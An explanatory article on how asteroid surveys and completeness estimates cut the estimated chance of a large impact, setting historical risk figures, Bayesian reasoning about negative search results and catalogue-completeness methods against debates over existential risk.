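# How asteroid surveys and the fossil record lowered estimates of natural extinction risk

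## How dangerous did asteroids look before the surveys?

Natural extinction risk is the chance that a process humans did not start, such as an asteroid impact, a volcanic eruption or the explosion of a nearby star, will kill every human being. Two lines of evidence have lowered estimates of it. Astronomers have spent three decades searching for asteroids that could hit the Earth. They have found most of the large ones, and none of those will hit in the coming century. Other researchers have reasoned from the fossil record that a species that has already lasted for hundreds of thousands of years is unlikely to face much danger from nature in any one century. People who study threats to humanity's long-term future use both results to argue that human activity now produces nearly all of the danger, and that artificial intelligence (AI) produces the largest part of it.

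The baseline for asteroid risk is a set of estimates from the early 1990s, when astronomers had found fewer than a tenth of the kilometre-sized asteroids that could hit the Earth.

### Terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. According to a report by the Future of Humanity Institute (2015), the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the concept, and "extinction risk" is sometimes the better phrase because everyone understands it. But extinction risk is narrower, since it covers only outcomes in which no humans survive. If a collapse left survivors whose descendants could never recover, it would be an existential catastrophe but not an extinction.

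Natural risks come from processes that humans did not start. Anthropogenic risks come from human activity, and the usual examples are nuclear war, engineered pathogens and AI. In *Dinosaurs, dodos, humans?*, Bostrom (2009) classed many of the biggest existential risks as anthropogenic.

In the literature on impacts, "global catastrophe" means an event that kills more than a quarter of the world's people. That would be worse than any war in history but far short of extinction.

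A near-Earth object is an asteroid or comet whose orbit brings it within 1.3 Earth-Sun distances of the Sun. Nearly all are asteroids. Through most telescopes an asteroid is only a point of light, so astronomers record its absolute magnitude, written H, which is the brightness it would have at one Earth-Sun distance from both the Sun and the Earth. A lower H means a brighter body, and usually a larger one. To estimate a diameter from H, astronomers have to assume how much sunlight the surface reflects, because a small pale asteroid can have the same H as a larger dark one. CNEOS's *NEO Groups*, a guide from the NASA office that tracks these bodies, equates an H of 22 with about 140 metres. An H of 18 corresponds to roughly a kilometre.

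### How the hazard entered science and politics

Scientists had warned of impacts since at least 1941, when the Harvard astronomer Fletcher Watson wrote about an asteroid a few miles wide crashing into the Earth. Little came of these warnings until around 1980, according to *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* (Chapman 1998). Clark Chapman, a planetary scientist, took part in many of the meetings he describes, so his history is partly a memoir.

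In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter, a geologist, and two colleagues published a paper in *Science* on a thin layer of sediment at Gubbio in Italy. The layer was unusually rich in iridium, a metal that is scarce in the Earth's crust and much more common in asteroids and comets. It dated from 65 million years ago, when the dinosaurs and about half of all species disappeared. The team proposed that an asteroid some 10 kilometres wide had hit the Earth and caused the extinction. Many palaeontologists resisted the idea, but most scientists accepted the impact explanation after geologists identified a crater of the right age and size, at least 180 kilometres across, at Chicxulub in Mexico in 1991.

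The Alvarez hypothesis concerned the distant past, but in July 1981 NASA convened a workshop at Snowmass, Colorado, under the geologist Eugene Shoemaker, to consider what impacts might do to people now. Chapman and Morrison reported several years later, in *Risk to Civilization*, that some participants had put the chance of an impact destroying civilisation at about 1 in 100,000 per year. These participants thought the true figure could be as high as 1 in 3,000 or as low as 1 in 10 million, a more than three-thousandfold range that suggests how little anyone knew. The workshop's report never appeared because Shoemaker had taken on too much and did not finish it.

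Chapman and the NASA astronomer David Morrison retold the Snowmass story in a popular book in 1989, and the following year Congress directed NASA to study how to find dangerous asteroids faster. The resulting report, *The Spaceguard Survey* (Morrison, 1992), written by an international committee that Morrison chaired, proposed six 2.5-metre telescopes around the world. They would find 90 per cent of the Earth-crossing asteroids wider than a kilometre within 25 years. The telescopes would cost about $50 million to build and $10 million a year to run, and NASA did very little about the proposal.

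In July 1994, fragments of comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 struck Jupiter. The impacts made front pages for a week and left dark spots as large as the Earth, which amateurs could see through small telescopes. Congress asked for a new search plan before the last fragment hit, and by August NASA had set up a committee under Eugene Shoemaker to write it. The survey formally began in 1998.

### How often, and how bad

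Chapman and Morrison published their risk estimate in *Nature* early in 1994, a few months before the comet hit, after *Science* had declined to send the paper to reviewers. *The Impact Hazard* (Morrison, Chapman and Slovic, 1993), a draft chapter that appeared in a University of Arizona volume the next year, explains the calculation in more detail. Paul Slovic studies how people perceive risk.

Estimating the danger requires knowing how often impacts of each size occur and how many people each would kill. Astronomers could estimate the frequency without a full survey of asteroids by counting craters on the Moon, which has passed through the same debris as the Earth and preserves them. They dated the cratered surfaces using rocks the Apollo astronauts brought back, then divided each surface's crater count by its age to get an impact rate. Calculations from the asteroids and comets already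 known gave a similar rate. Morrison and colleagues judged the average rate reliable to within a factor of two.

Large impacts are much rarer than small ones. In the table that Morrison and colleagues compiled, an object about 75 metres wide hits Earth roughly once every thousand years, and one about 3 kilometres wide roughly once every million. Each tenfold increase in energy makes an impact about four times rarer.

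Deaths follow a less regular pattern. Smaller impacts on land kill by blast, and there was one real case to scale from. In 1908 an object exploded over the Tunguska river in Siberia with an energy of 10 to 20 megatons and flattened about 1,000 square kilometres of forest. The area of destruction grows as the two-thirds power of the energy. At the average population density of the Earth's land, an explosion of Y megatons would therefore kill about 2,000 × Y^(2/3) people, which is some 14,000 for a second Tunguska and 20 million for a million megatons. A tenfold rise in energy multiplies the deaths by about 4.6 but makes the event about four times rarer, so the expected number of deaths per year rises only slowly with size.

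Above a certain size, an asteroid would do most of its harm through dust. The impact would throw so much fine dust into the stratosphere that sunlight would dim over the whole planet for months. A temperature drop of only a few degrees is enough to make harvests fail, and few countries store a year's worth of food, so people would starve even on continents the blast never touched. The size at which this happens is the threshold for global catastrophe, and the estimated risk depends almost entirely on where that threshold is set.

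The atmospheric scientist Brian Toon did the calculations behind the choice of threshold. He estimated that an impact of 100,000 megatons would cool the climate about as much as the 1815 eruption of the volcano Tambora, with crop failures across a region. At a million megatons, from a stony asteroid about 2 kilometres wide, less than 1 per cent of sunlight would get through and crops would freeze around the world. Toon and his co-authors called the range between those energies a grey area. Morrison and colleagues chose 500,000 megatons, towards its upper end. The *Nature* paper used a diameter of 1.5 kilometres, and *Impact lethality and risks in today's world* (Chapman 2002) still used that figure eight years later. Both thresholds had wide margins of uncertainty. Morrison and colleagues allowed for a factor of ten in energy either way, or diameters from just under 1 to just under 4 kilometres,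 and later researchers have questioned even that range.

The death toll at the threshold is less well supported than the frequency. *Hazard of Cosmic Impacts*, the chapter on risk in the 1992 Spaceguard report, defined a global catastrophe as an impact with any of these effects: the loss of most of the world's crops for a year, the death of more than a quarter of humanity, a climate like that of a "nuclear winter", or a threat to the stability and future of civilisation. The chapter acknowledged that little work existed on the economic and social consequences. The figure of a quarter was therefore stipulated. Toon's physics could show when harvests would fail, but nobody had modelled how many people would then die.

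With those assumptions, Morrison and colleagues worked out the average number of deaths per year from impacts of each size:

| Type of impact | Energy (megatons) | Diameter | Average deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks up high in the atmosphere | under 10 | under 50 m | under 1 |
| Similar to Tunguska | 10 to 2,000 | 50 to 300 m | 20 |
| Regional, on land | 2,000 to 500,000 | 300 m to 2 km | 30 |
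| Regional, in the ocean | 2,000 to 500,000 | 300 m to 2 km | 300 (very uncertain) |
| Just above the global threshold | 500,000 to 10 million | 2 to 4 km | 3,000 |
| Mass extinction | over 10 million | over 4 km | under 300 |

The jump to 3,000 comes from the dust. A land impact of a million megatons would kill about 20 million people by blast and an assumed 1.5 billion through famine caused by the dust, yet it is hardly rarer than impacts just below the threshold. Above the threshold, deaths per impact soon level off because they cannot exceed the world's population, while impacts keep getting rarer. Expected deaths therefore peak at or a little above the threshold, which is why the astronomers wanted a survey of bodies wider than a kilometre and showed little interest in the far more numerous small ones.

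In nearly every century, large impacts kill no one. The average of 3,000 deaths a year comes from spreading 1.5 billion deaths over half a million years.

### From one impact in 500,000 years to one death in 20,000

The Spaceguard chapter sets out the sum for an individual:

- Impacts at or above the threshold happen about once in 500,000 years, so the chance of one in any given year is 1 in 500,000.
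- Such an impact kills a quarter of humanity, so a person alive at the time has a 1 in 4 chance of dying.
- The yearly chance of dying in this way is 1/500,000 × 1/4, or 1 in 2,000,000.

Over a seventy-year life, that yearly risk adds up to about 1 in 29,000, and over a hundred years to 1 in 20,000. Morrison and colleagues also published a lifetime risk of about 1 in 20,000, but theirs includes deaths from tsunamis caused by large ocean impacts. The rows of their table add up to at most about 3,650 deaths a year, which in a world of five billion people is a yearly risk of 1 in 1.4 million, or 1 in 20,000 over seventy years. Depending on where the threshold lay within their range, the lifetime risk could be anywhere from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 100,000.

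The *Nature* paper put the chance of dying in an impact at 1 in 20,000, though secondary sources sometimes give its figure as 1 in 40,000. The Planetary Society's *Sizing Up the Threat from Near-Earth Objects (NEOs)* prints a list of causes of death, credited to the paper, with impacts at 1 in 40,000. That figure is half the published risk because the article assumes one global impact in a million years rather than in half a million. Chapman (1998), in *Statement on The Threat of Impact by Near-Earth Asteroids*, gave a committee of Congress the same list with impacts at 1 in 20,000 and every other line identical. When the paper was published, Ball, in *Beware bolts from the blue*, also told newspaper readers that they were as likely to die in an impact as in an aeroplane crash, which both versions of the list put at 1 in 20,000.

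The list gives lifetime chances of death for people in the United States. In Chapman's version, an American had a 1 in 20,000 chance of dying in an impact, about the same as in an air crash and higher than in a flood (1 in 30,000) or a tornado (1 in 60,000). Deaths from venomous animals (1 in 100,000), fireworks (1 in a million) and botulism (1 in three million) were less likely still. Road accidents (1 in 100), murder (1 in 300) and fires (1 in 800) were far more likely to kill an American than an impact was. A fatal gun accident (1 in 2,500) was eight times as likely as death by impact, and electrocution (1 in 5,000) was four times as likely.

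The comparison somewhat overstates the relative danger of asteroids. Floods and storms kill few Americans because the country can afford warnings and sound buildings. They kill far more people in poorer places, whereas the risk from a global impact is much the same everywhere. For the world as a whole, Morrison and colleagues ranked cyclones, floods and earthquakes well above impacts. Their estimate of the impact risk was still startling for a danger that had killed nobody in recorded history, but it was lower than the one from Snowmass. The estimated yearly risk to an individual fell about twentyfold between 1981 and 1994, entirely because assumptions changed. The assumed interval between catastrophes lengthened from 100,000 to 500,000 years, and Morrison and colleagues now assumed that three in four people would survive one.

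### A person's death and the end of the species

The figure of 1 in 20,000 is one person's chance of being killed. About four-fifths of it comes from impacts just above the threshold, which most of humanity would survive. The Spaceguard report explicitly did not mean "an apocalypse that would threaten the survival of the human species", and its threshold impact has less than 1 per cent of the energy of the one that ended the dinosaurs.

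Extinction would take an impact closer in size to the one that killed the dinosaurs, which happens perhaps once in 100 million years. If one killed all five billion people then alive, the average would be 50 deaths a year, far fewer than 3,000. Astronomers already knew in 1993 that no asteroid that large was on an Earth-crossing orbit, so the only remaining threat of that size was a comet from the outer solar system. Morrison and colleagues therefore put the chance of human extinction by impact below 1 in 100 million a year, or 1 in a million a century. They estimated the chance of a global catastrophe at about 1 in 5,000 a century, at least 200 times higher. In *How a Near-Earth Object Impact Might Affect Society*, a paper for government officials, Chapman (2003) classed objects wider than 10 kilometres as being of "no practical concern".

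Which asteroids looked most dangerous thus depends on whether one is concerned with deaths or only with extinction. Those one to a few kilometres wide were the main concern for preventing deaths, and the surveys set out to find them. The risk of extinction came mainly from the rare giants and looked tiny even before any survey began. Existential risk, as defined above, falls somewhere between, because a civilisation that lost a quarter of its people and its harvests might conceivably never recover. Morrison and colleagues thought such an impact would probably destabilise modern civilisation, but they did not estimate how likely the damage was to be permanent.

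## How can finding an asteroid lower the risk of being hit?

The 1994 estimate of the odds of dying in an impact covered asteroids that astronomers had mostly not yet seen. By the start of 2004 they had found about half of the thousand or so thought to be wider than a kilometre, and none of the ones found was going to hit the Earth in the next century. Supporters of the search said it had made the world safer, although nobody had moved an asteroid. *NEO News (01/15/04) Risk Reduction*, an issue of Morrison's newsletter (Morrison, 2004), includes the views of several people who disagreed about whether that claim made sense.

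### The argument of 2004

David Tholen, an astronomer at the University of Hawaii, argued that the risk was the same as it had been five years earlier. If no asteroid wider than a kilometre is on course for the Earth, the risk is zero and always was, though astronomers did not know it. Only a change in an asteroid's orbit could change the risk. Rusty Schweickart, a former astronaut at the B612 Foundation, a group concerned with asteroid deflection, agreed that the surveys had corrected people's knowledge of the danger without changing the danger itself.

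Alan Harris of the Space Science Institute started from the same fact and reached the opposite conclusion. Orbits are deterministic, so each asteroid either will or will not hit the Earth in the next hundred years. Until astronomers find a particular asteroid they cannot tell which, and the best they can do is to give it the average chance for asteroids of its kind. Once they have found it and worked out its orbit, they can usually strike it off the list. The chance per asteroid stays constant while the number of asteroids it applies to shrinks:

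residual risk = chance of impact per asteroid × number of asteroids not yet found

Residual risk is the danger from objects that astronomers have not yet found. Intrinsic risk is the danger from the whole population, as estimated before astronomers have found any and ruled them out as threats. It is calculated the same way as residual risk, but with the total number of asteroids instead of the number still undiscovered. If a hundred asteroids are undiscovered, finding one and ruling it out as a threat cuts the residual risk by a hundredth.

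Astronomers estimate the chance of impact per asteroid by calculating how often real or simulated asteroids would come close to the Earth. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (2025) describes a 2002 calculation based on all 244 asteroids known in July 2001 that were brighter than an H of 18 and came closer to the Sun than the Earth does. The result agreed with one Shoemaker published about twenty years earlier. More recent studies follow simulated asteroids drawn from models of the whole population.

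Tholen and Harris used the word "risk" differently but did not disagree about any asteroid. In Tholen's sense, the risk of a large impact this century is either zero or one, and nobody has ever known which. Astronomers inferred the 1994 figure of 1 in 20,000 from lunar craters and a partial count of asteroids, so it was not a risk in that sense either. Anyone who accepts that figure as a measure of danger has to accept the lower one that the same reasoning gives with more evidence. Tholen is still right that an asteroid on course to hit Earth will hit it whether or not anyone has seen it, unless someone deflects it.

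Chapman agreed with Harris that finding 90 per cent of the large asteroids would make the chance of dying in an impact ten times smaller, provided that none of those found was on a collision course. He used to tell audiences that a mile-wide asteroid was more likely to hit the Earth in the next year than they were to be dealt a royal flush in their next hand of poker, which happens about once in 650,000 deals. By 2004 he had to say that the royal flush was more likely.

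Morrison pointed out that part of the fall in estimated risk came from revised assumptions rather than from finding asteroids and ruling out impacts. In 1990 astronomers thought there were about 2,000 near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometre, but by 2004 their best estimate was about 1,000. That halved the intrinsic risk and lowered the lifetime chance of dying in an impact from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 40,000, the figure in the Planetary Society's list. Morrison also thought it prudent to raise the threshold for a global catastrophe from 1.5 to 2 kilometres, which halved the risk again. Together, these two revisions lengthened the expected interval between such impacts from half a million to two million years.

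### From 1 in 6,000 to 1 in 120,000

The best-known figures for the effect of the surveys come from *The Precipice* (2020), a book on existential risk by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. They give the chance of an impact per century:

| Diameter | Estimated number | Share found | Average century | Next century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 km | about 920 | about 95% | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 120,000 |
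| Over 10 km | about 4 | over 99% | 1 in 1.5 million | under 1 in 150 million |

The "average century" column shows the intrinsic risk and the "next century" column shows the residual risk. Harris's formula reproduces the top row. If 920 asteroids together have a 1 in 6,000 chance of producing an impact in a century, each has a chance of about 1 in 5.5 million. Partly because new ones now rarely turn up, astronomers estimate that they have found 95 per cent of the 920, which leaves about 46 undiscovered. Multiplying 46 by 1 in 5.5 million gives a residual risk of 1 in 120,000.

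The starting figure is reasonably secure. Live Science's *'Planet killer' asteroids pose no threat to Earth* gives the usual estimate of one kilometre-scale impact every 600,000 to 700,000 years, or a chance of 1 in 6,000 to 1 in 7,000 per century. The 1992 Spaceguard report's interval of 500,000 years gives 1 in 5,000. The search accounts for a 20-fold reduction, which lowers that to 1 in 100,000. Newberry (2021), in *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?*, compares the older 1 in 5,000 with Ord's 1 in 120,000, so the reduction appears to be 24-fold. This difference is trivial compared with the uncertainty in either estimate.

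The formula is based on the assumption that the undiscovered asteroids are typical of the whole group. If they were on unusually dangerous orbits, finding 95 per cent of the group would remove less than 95 per cent of the risk. If they were mostly small, the expected damage would fall by more than the chance of an impact would.

### Does a search that finds nothing count as evidence?

The grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy wrote in *Asteroid detection*, its assessment of the field, that tracking the large asteroids "eliminates much of the estimated risk due to asteroids". A critic in a 2013 online discussion thought this was a trick. The critic argued that the estimated risk would have risen sharply if astronomers had found an asteroid on a collision course, but that finding none only kept the estimate from rising. The critic later conceded that the estimate must fall a little, but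 compared this to a driver glancing round and seeing no car heading straight at him, which lowers his chance of an accident this year by a negligible amount.

The argument is mathematically wrong. Suppose the chance of an impact this century is 1 in 6,000 and astronomers are about to check 95 per cent of the asteroids that could cause it. The chance that they will find one on a collision course is 95 per cent of 1 in 6,000, or about 1 in 6,300. If they do, their estimate will rise to near certainty. Their estimate before the search must equal the average of the possible estimates after it, each weighted by its probability. If the estimate stayed at 1 in 6,000 when they found no such asteroid, that average would be about 1 in 3,100, almost twice the estimate they started with. The estimate must therefore fall if they find none.

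Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability on new evidence, gives the size of the drop. If q is the intrinsic risk and c is the share of it that the search covers, then after a search that finds no threat the risk is

q(1 − c) / (1 − qc)

If q is 1 in 6,000 and c is 95 per cent, this comes to 1 in 119,981. Harris's multiplication gives 1 in 120,000. The two figures are close because q is small.

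The critic was right that the two results are lopsided. Finding a threat would raise the probability by nearly 100 percentage points, while finding none lowers it by less than 0.02 of a point. But a risk that starts at 0.017 per cent cannot fall by more than that, and a twentyfold reduction matters a good deal when comparing one small risk with another. The comparison with the driver does not fit, because a glance covers a few seconds of a year's traffic, while the survey covers most of the relevant asteroids for the whole century.

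The critic's stronger point was that craters record everything that has hit the Earth or the Moon, whereas surveys can rule out impacts only from near-Earth asteroids. If a tenth of the intrinsic risk came from bodies that the surveys cannot cover, finding 95 per cent of the asteroids would lower the risk from 1 in 6,000 to only about 1 in 41,000. Astronomers think the true share is much smaller. Comets are the main candidates, and Ord reports NASA's standard view that they are about a hundred times less likely to hit than asteroids are. Even so, Newberry considers it plausible that comets pose about as much risk of a catastrophic impact as the asteroids not yet found. Including comets would then double the remaining risk to about 1 in 60,000, still a tenth of the original 1 in 6,000.

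The critic also said that the surveys had not changed the background frequency of impacts, and nobody in the discussion disputed this. The expected number of large impacts over a hundred thousand years should be the same as it was before anyone built a survey telescope. The right figure is therefore the intrinsic risk for the distant past or the far future, and the residual risk for this century.

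### When the asteroid is already known

In the 2004 exchange, the journalist Oliver Morton divided the danger into the risk from unknown objects and the risk from known ones. Spaceguard had reduced the first without adding to the second, so the total had fallen. If astronomers had found an asteroid on a collision course, the risk from known objects would have jumped, and people would have been less safe by this accounting but better off for knowing. Morton concluded that Spaceguard's purpose was to measure how safe people were, and that it "is not meant to make us safe".

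Astronomers cannot always rule out an impact as soon as they find an asteroid. A few nights of observation leave a range of possible orbits, some of which may end with the asteroid hitting the Earth. The European Space Agency's *Risk list*, a catalogue of every object with a calculated impact probability above zero, had 2,203 entries on 5 November 2026. Asteroids usually leave such lists when more observations narrow the range of orbits.

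As astronomers track an asteroid, the estimated chance that it will hit the Earth often rises before falling to almost nothing. Early in 2025 the estimate for the asteroid 2024 YR4 hitting the Earth in 2032 climbed to about 3 per cent, then dropped almost to zero within a week. The asteroid's course had not changed, but each new observation shrank the region of space where it might be on the day of its 2032 approach. The Earth took up a growing share of that region until the region became too small to include it. An astronomer interviewed in the University of Maryland's *How a Newly Spotted Space Rock Went From Terrifying to ‘Quite Interesting’* expected the chance of impact at each later approach to be lower again, perhaps by a factor of ten.

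A search prevents deaths only if it finds a real threat, though it can lower the estimated risk without finding one. Newberry treats the search as a purchase of information with two possible results. If it finds nothing, he counts the benefit as close to zero. If it finds an asteroid on course to hit Earth, he assumes a 1 in 20 chance that the warning would avert the disaster and save 1.9 billion lives. With a 1 in 5,000 chance of finding such an asteroid and a total cost of $600 million, the search cost about $31,600 for each life it could expect to save. Newberry says the 1 in 20 figure is a placeholder. His calculation also leaves out one benefit of finding nothing, which is that governments can spend their money on other dangers.

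### The largest asteroids

Astronomers think they have found all four asteroids wider than 10 kilometres, so Ord's figure of 99 per cent for this group must refer to their confidence that there is no fifth. In *#72*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord explained that astronomers were not completely sure, but that they had not found a new one for a long time and such large bodies should be easy to see. The chance of a hit in the next century was therefore at most about a hundredth of the average.

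If four large asteroids together carry a risk of 1 in 1.5 million a century, each carries 1 in 6 million. A residual risk of 1 in 150 million, a hundredth of their combined risk, then corresponds to a 4 per cent chance that one more remains undiscovered. Ord gives 1 in 150 million as an upper limit, so he may have thought the chance was lower.

William MacAskill, also a philosopher at Oxford, gives similar numbers in *What We Owe the Future*. He puts the yearly risk at 1 in 200 million before Spaceguard and less than 1 in 15 billion now, "one hundred times lower". Over a century, these become 1 in 2 million and 1 in 150 million, a 75-fold drop. MacAskill credits Spaceguard with the whole drop, which is too generous, since astronomers had already ruled out an Earth-crossing asteroid of that size by 1993.

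The figure of 1 in 150 million is the chance of an impact, not of extinction, although Newberry describes it as the chance of extinction in a passage on future searches. Elsewhere he assumes only that such an impact would have at least a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, and Ord told his interviewers that the true probability was unclear. The figure also excludes comets, so the hundredfold reduction applies only to asteroids. Ord said in the same interview that 10-kilometre comets hit about as often as asteroids of that size.

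### How long a clearance lasts

When astronomers rule out an impact by an asteroid, they normally do so for about the next hundred years. *The hazardous km-sized NEOs of the next thousands of years* (Fuentes-Muñoz, Scheeres and colleagues, 2023) explains why predictions get worse after that. If the estimate of an asteroid's speed is slightly wrong, the asteroid runs ahead of or behind its predicted position, and the gap grows with every orbit. After a few centuries it could be anywhere along its orbit. Close passes by planets make predictions much worse, because two paths that are almost the same before the pass can be far apart after it. The asteroid 2003 QO104 will pass close to the Earth in 2220, and astronomers cannot predict its path after that.

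To look further ahead, Fuentes-Muñoz and colleagues used the fact that an asteroid can hit the Earth only if its orbit passes close enough to the Earth's and both bodies reach that place at the same time. The timing soon becomes unpredictable, but the gap between the orbits changes slowly, and astronomers can often forecast it for a thousand years or more. If the gap stays wide, the asteroid cannot hit, wherever it is along its orbit.

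The team took the known near-Earth asteroids about a kilometre wide or larger and simulated 21 slightly different versions of each orbit over a thousand years. They looked for asteroids whose orbits would come within 1.5 million kilometres of the Earth's, nearly four times the distance to the Moon. The orbits of 40 are that close now, and almost 150 will be at some point in the millennium. The team could rule out an impact by the rest, which are the large majority. For those that came close, they estimated the chance of a pass nearer than the Moon during the periods when the asteroid's position was uncertain. The chance was above zero for 28 of them and highest for 1994 PC1, at about 1 in 6,600 a year averaged over the millennium. A collision is much less likely than a pass nearer than the Moon, since a circle with the Moon's distance as its radius has about 3,600 times the area of the Earth's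 disc.

The Live Science headline, that these asteroids pose no threat for at least a thousand years, therefore overstates the study's findings. Fuentes-Muñoz and colleagues cleared most of the known asteroids and ranked the others for further observation. With only 21 versions of each orbit, they were not trying to detect very unlikely impacts, and their forecast could not cover undiscovered asteroids.

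Astronomers can extend the period for which they have ruled out an impact by continuing to observe an asteroid and recalculating its orbit, so they need to keep observing after a survey is finished. They lost one of the 28, 1950 DA, after tracking it for 17 days in 1950, and found it again only on the last day of 2000. It will not hit the Earth this century, but in 2014 Farnocchia and Chesley estimated a 1 in 4,000 chance that it will in 2880. By that estimate, 1950 DA is about thirty times as likely to hit the Earth in 2880 as all the undiscovered asteroids of 1 to 10 kilometres together are in the next hundred years.

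## How many large asteroids have been found, and how do astronomers know?

The residual risk depends on completeness, the share of asteroids of a given size that astronomers have found. Ord's figure of 1 in 120,000 for the next century is based on an assumed completeness of 95 per cent for asteroids 1 to 10 kilometres wide. Astronomers have to estimate completeness because they don't know exactly how many asteroids exist, and recent estimates range from 88 to 95 per cent.

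### The search

In 1995, Eugene Shoemaker's committee proposed finding 90 per cent of near-Earth objects wider than a kilometre within ten years. NASA adopted the goal in May 1998, when Carl Pilcher, its science director for solar system exploration, told a congressional subcommittee that the agency was committed to it. Many astronomers date the start of the Spaceguard Survey to that testimony, which made 2008 the deadline.

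Automated telescopes made most of the discoveries. They photograph the same patch of sky several times, and software picks out points of light that have moved against the stars. Astronomers send the positions to the Minor Planet Center, which keeps the official catalogue, and observers elsewhere follow the object until its orbit is clear. The University of Arizona started one such search, Spacewatch, in 1981. From 1997 to 2004 the most productive search was LINEAR, which a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran with money from NASA and the US Air Force. The Catalina Sky Survey, near Tucson, overtook it in 2005, according to *Internet of Spacecraft for Multi-planetary Defense and Prosperity* (2022).

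In 2003, halfway through the decade, Robert Jedicke and colleagues simulated the search and found that LINEAR could not reach the goal of 90 per cent by 2008. *A Strategy for Finding Near Earth Objects with the SDSS Telescope* proposed using another telescope for a dedicated survey of fainter objects, which it described as the only way to reach the goal.

By then NASA was already considering smaller asteroids. As *The NEO Surveyor Near Earth Asteroid Known Object Model* (2023) explains, once astronomers had found most of the kilometre-sized bodies, most of the remaining risk would come from smaller ones wider than 140 metres, which could devastate a region. A NASA study in 2003 estimated that finding 90 per cent of these would cut the remaining risk from sub-kilometre asteroids about tenfold. In 2005 Congress passed a law requiring NASA to find that 90 per cent by 2020.

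### How astronomers estimate the total

The simplest way to estimate how many large asteroids exist is to check what share of those a survey detects are already in the catalogue. Suppose astronomers detect 50 large asteroids over a few nights and find that 40 are already catalogued. If every asteroid is equally easy to detect, the 50 are a random sample of the population, so the catalogue is about 80 per cent complete. A catalogue of 800 would then imply a total of about 1,000. Ecologists estimate fish populations in much the same way, by marking the fish they catch and checking what share of the next catch is marked.

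Some asteroids are easier to detect than others, however. One that often passes close to the Earth in the night sky is probably already in the catalogue and will probably be detected again. Astronomers are likely to keep missing one that spends most of its time far away or near the Sun in the sky. The share of repeat detections therefore tends to overstate how complete the catalogue is.

Mixing asteroids of different sizes makes the error much worse. NEOWISE was a search for asteroids in images from WISE, an infrared space telescope that NASA launched in December 2009. *NEOWISE Observations of Near-Earth Objects* (Mainzer, Grav and colleagues, 2011) analysed a sample of 428 near-Earth asteroids from the search. Other astronomers had already discovered 314 (73 per cent) of them. The catalogue then held nearly 8,000 near-Earth objects of all sizes, so the simple method would give a total of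 about 11,000. But the paper estimated that there were 20,500 wider than 100 metres alone. Large asteroids are over-represented both in the catalogue and in any new set of detections, so astronomers have to estimate the number separately for each size.

Astronomers correct for the asteroids a telescope misses with a technique called debiasing. They simulate a large set of asteroids and work out which ones the telescope would have detected, based on records of where it pointed and how faint an object it could detect. If it would have detected 40 per cent of the simulated asteroids on a certain kind of orbit, and it found 20 real ones on such orbits, there are probably about 50. Repeating this for every kind of orbit and every brightness gives an estimate of the whole population.

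The most elaborate version is NEOMOD, a series of models that David Nesvorný and colleagues first built from Catalina's detections. They tested more than 100 million imaginary asteroids against the telescopes' records. They also simulated how asteroids escape from eleven regions of the main belt, between Mars and Jupiter, and end up near the Earth. These simulations gave them some basis for estimating how many asteroids follow orbits where Catalina's astronomers had found few or none.

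These methods count asteroids by brightness, which astronomers then have to convert to size. The standard formula is

D = (1,329 / √p) × 10^(−H/5)

where D is the diameter in kilometres, H is the absolute magnitude and p is the albedo, a measure of how much light the surface reflects. With the usual average albedo of 0.14, an asteroid with an H of 17.75 is one kilometre wide. If its surface is dark, with an albedo of 0.05, it is 1.7 kilometres wide. If the surface is pale, with an albedo of 0.3, the width is only 0.7 kilometres. Most published counts of "kilometre-sized" asteroids are really counts of those brighter than an H of 17.75.

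The catalogue's values of H also contain errors, which on average have made asteroids look slightly too bright and therefore too big. When Harris and Paul Chodas of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory corrected for this in 2023, their estimate of the number of large asteroids fell by about 10 per cent. Completeness should hardly change, because the correction lowers both the number found and the estimated total.

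Infrared telescopes avoid most of the albedo problem because they detect an asteroid's heat. If two asteroids are the same size but one reflects 5 per cent of sunlight and the other 25 per cent, the second is five times as bright in visible light. The heat they give off differs by only about a quarter, because the first absorbs 95 per cent of the sunlight and the second 75 per cent. NEOWISE therefore gave much better size estimates, and it picked up dark asteroids that searches in visible light tend to miss. It depended on observers on the ground to confirm the orbits of new objects, and 22 of its candidates were lost because nobody followed them up.

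### Estimates from 2008 to 2026

Harris reviewed the first ten years of Spaceguard in a June 2008 commentary for *Nature*, which Morrison (2008) reprinted in *NEO News (07/01/08) Population and impact frequency*. Astronomers had found 742 near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometre, and Harris estimated a total of 940, which made the catalogue 79 per cent complete. Later that month, Lindley Johnson of NASA Headquarters counted 744 and put completeness at 86 per cent, which implies a total of about 865. Harris therefore thought that about 200 asteroids were still missing, while Johnson's figure implies only about 120.

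By either count, NASA had missed its deadline. Harris considered this a pedantic point, because the asteroids already catalogued accounted for more than 90 per cent of the risk. The biggest asteroids are the easiest to find and would do the most damage, so the asteroids found so far account for a larger share of the risk than of the total number.

Three years later, Mainzer and colleagues used NEOWISE data to estimate that there were 981 near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometre, give or take 19, and concluded that astronomers had met the 90 per cent goal. *Asteroid census reduces risk to Earth* (Cooper 2011) reported that astronomers had found 911 of them, or 93 per cent. The rise from 742 to 911 probably reflects different ways of converting brightness to size as well as new discoveries. Morrison had warned in 2008 that the models' different assumptions made their detailed results hard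 to compare.

*The Debiased Near-Earth Object Population from ATLAS Telescopes* (Deienno, Denneau and colleagues, 2024) gives the lowest of the recent estimates. The four ATLAS telescopes, two in Hawaii, one in South Africa and one in Chile, scan the sky for asteroids about to hit the Earth. The table compares this estimate with earlier ones. The last column shows Ord's intrinsic risk of 1 in 6,000 a century multiplied by the share of asteroids not yet found.

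| Estimate | Basis | Completeness above 1 km | Residual risk per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harris, 2008 | Repeat detections | 79% | 1 in 29,000 |
| NASA, 2008 | Nearly the same catalogue, smaller total | 86% | 1 in 43,000 |
| Mainzer and colleagues, 2011 | Infrared detections | 93% | 1 in 86,000 |
| Harris and Chodas, 2021 | Repeat detections from all surveys | about 95% | 1 in 120,000 |
| NEOMOD2, 2024 | Debiased Catalina detections | 91% (87 to 95) | 1 in 67,000 |
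| Deienno and colleagues, 2024 | Debiased ATLAS detections | 88% (86 to 91) | 1 in 50,000 |

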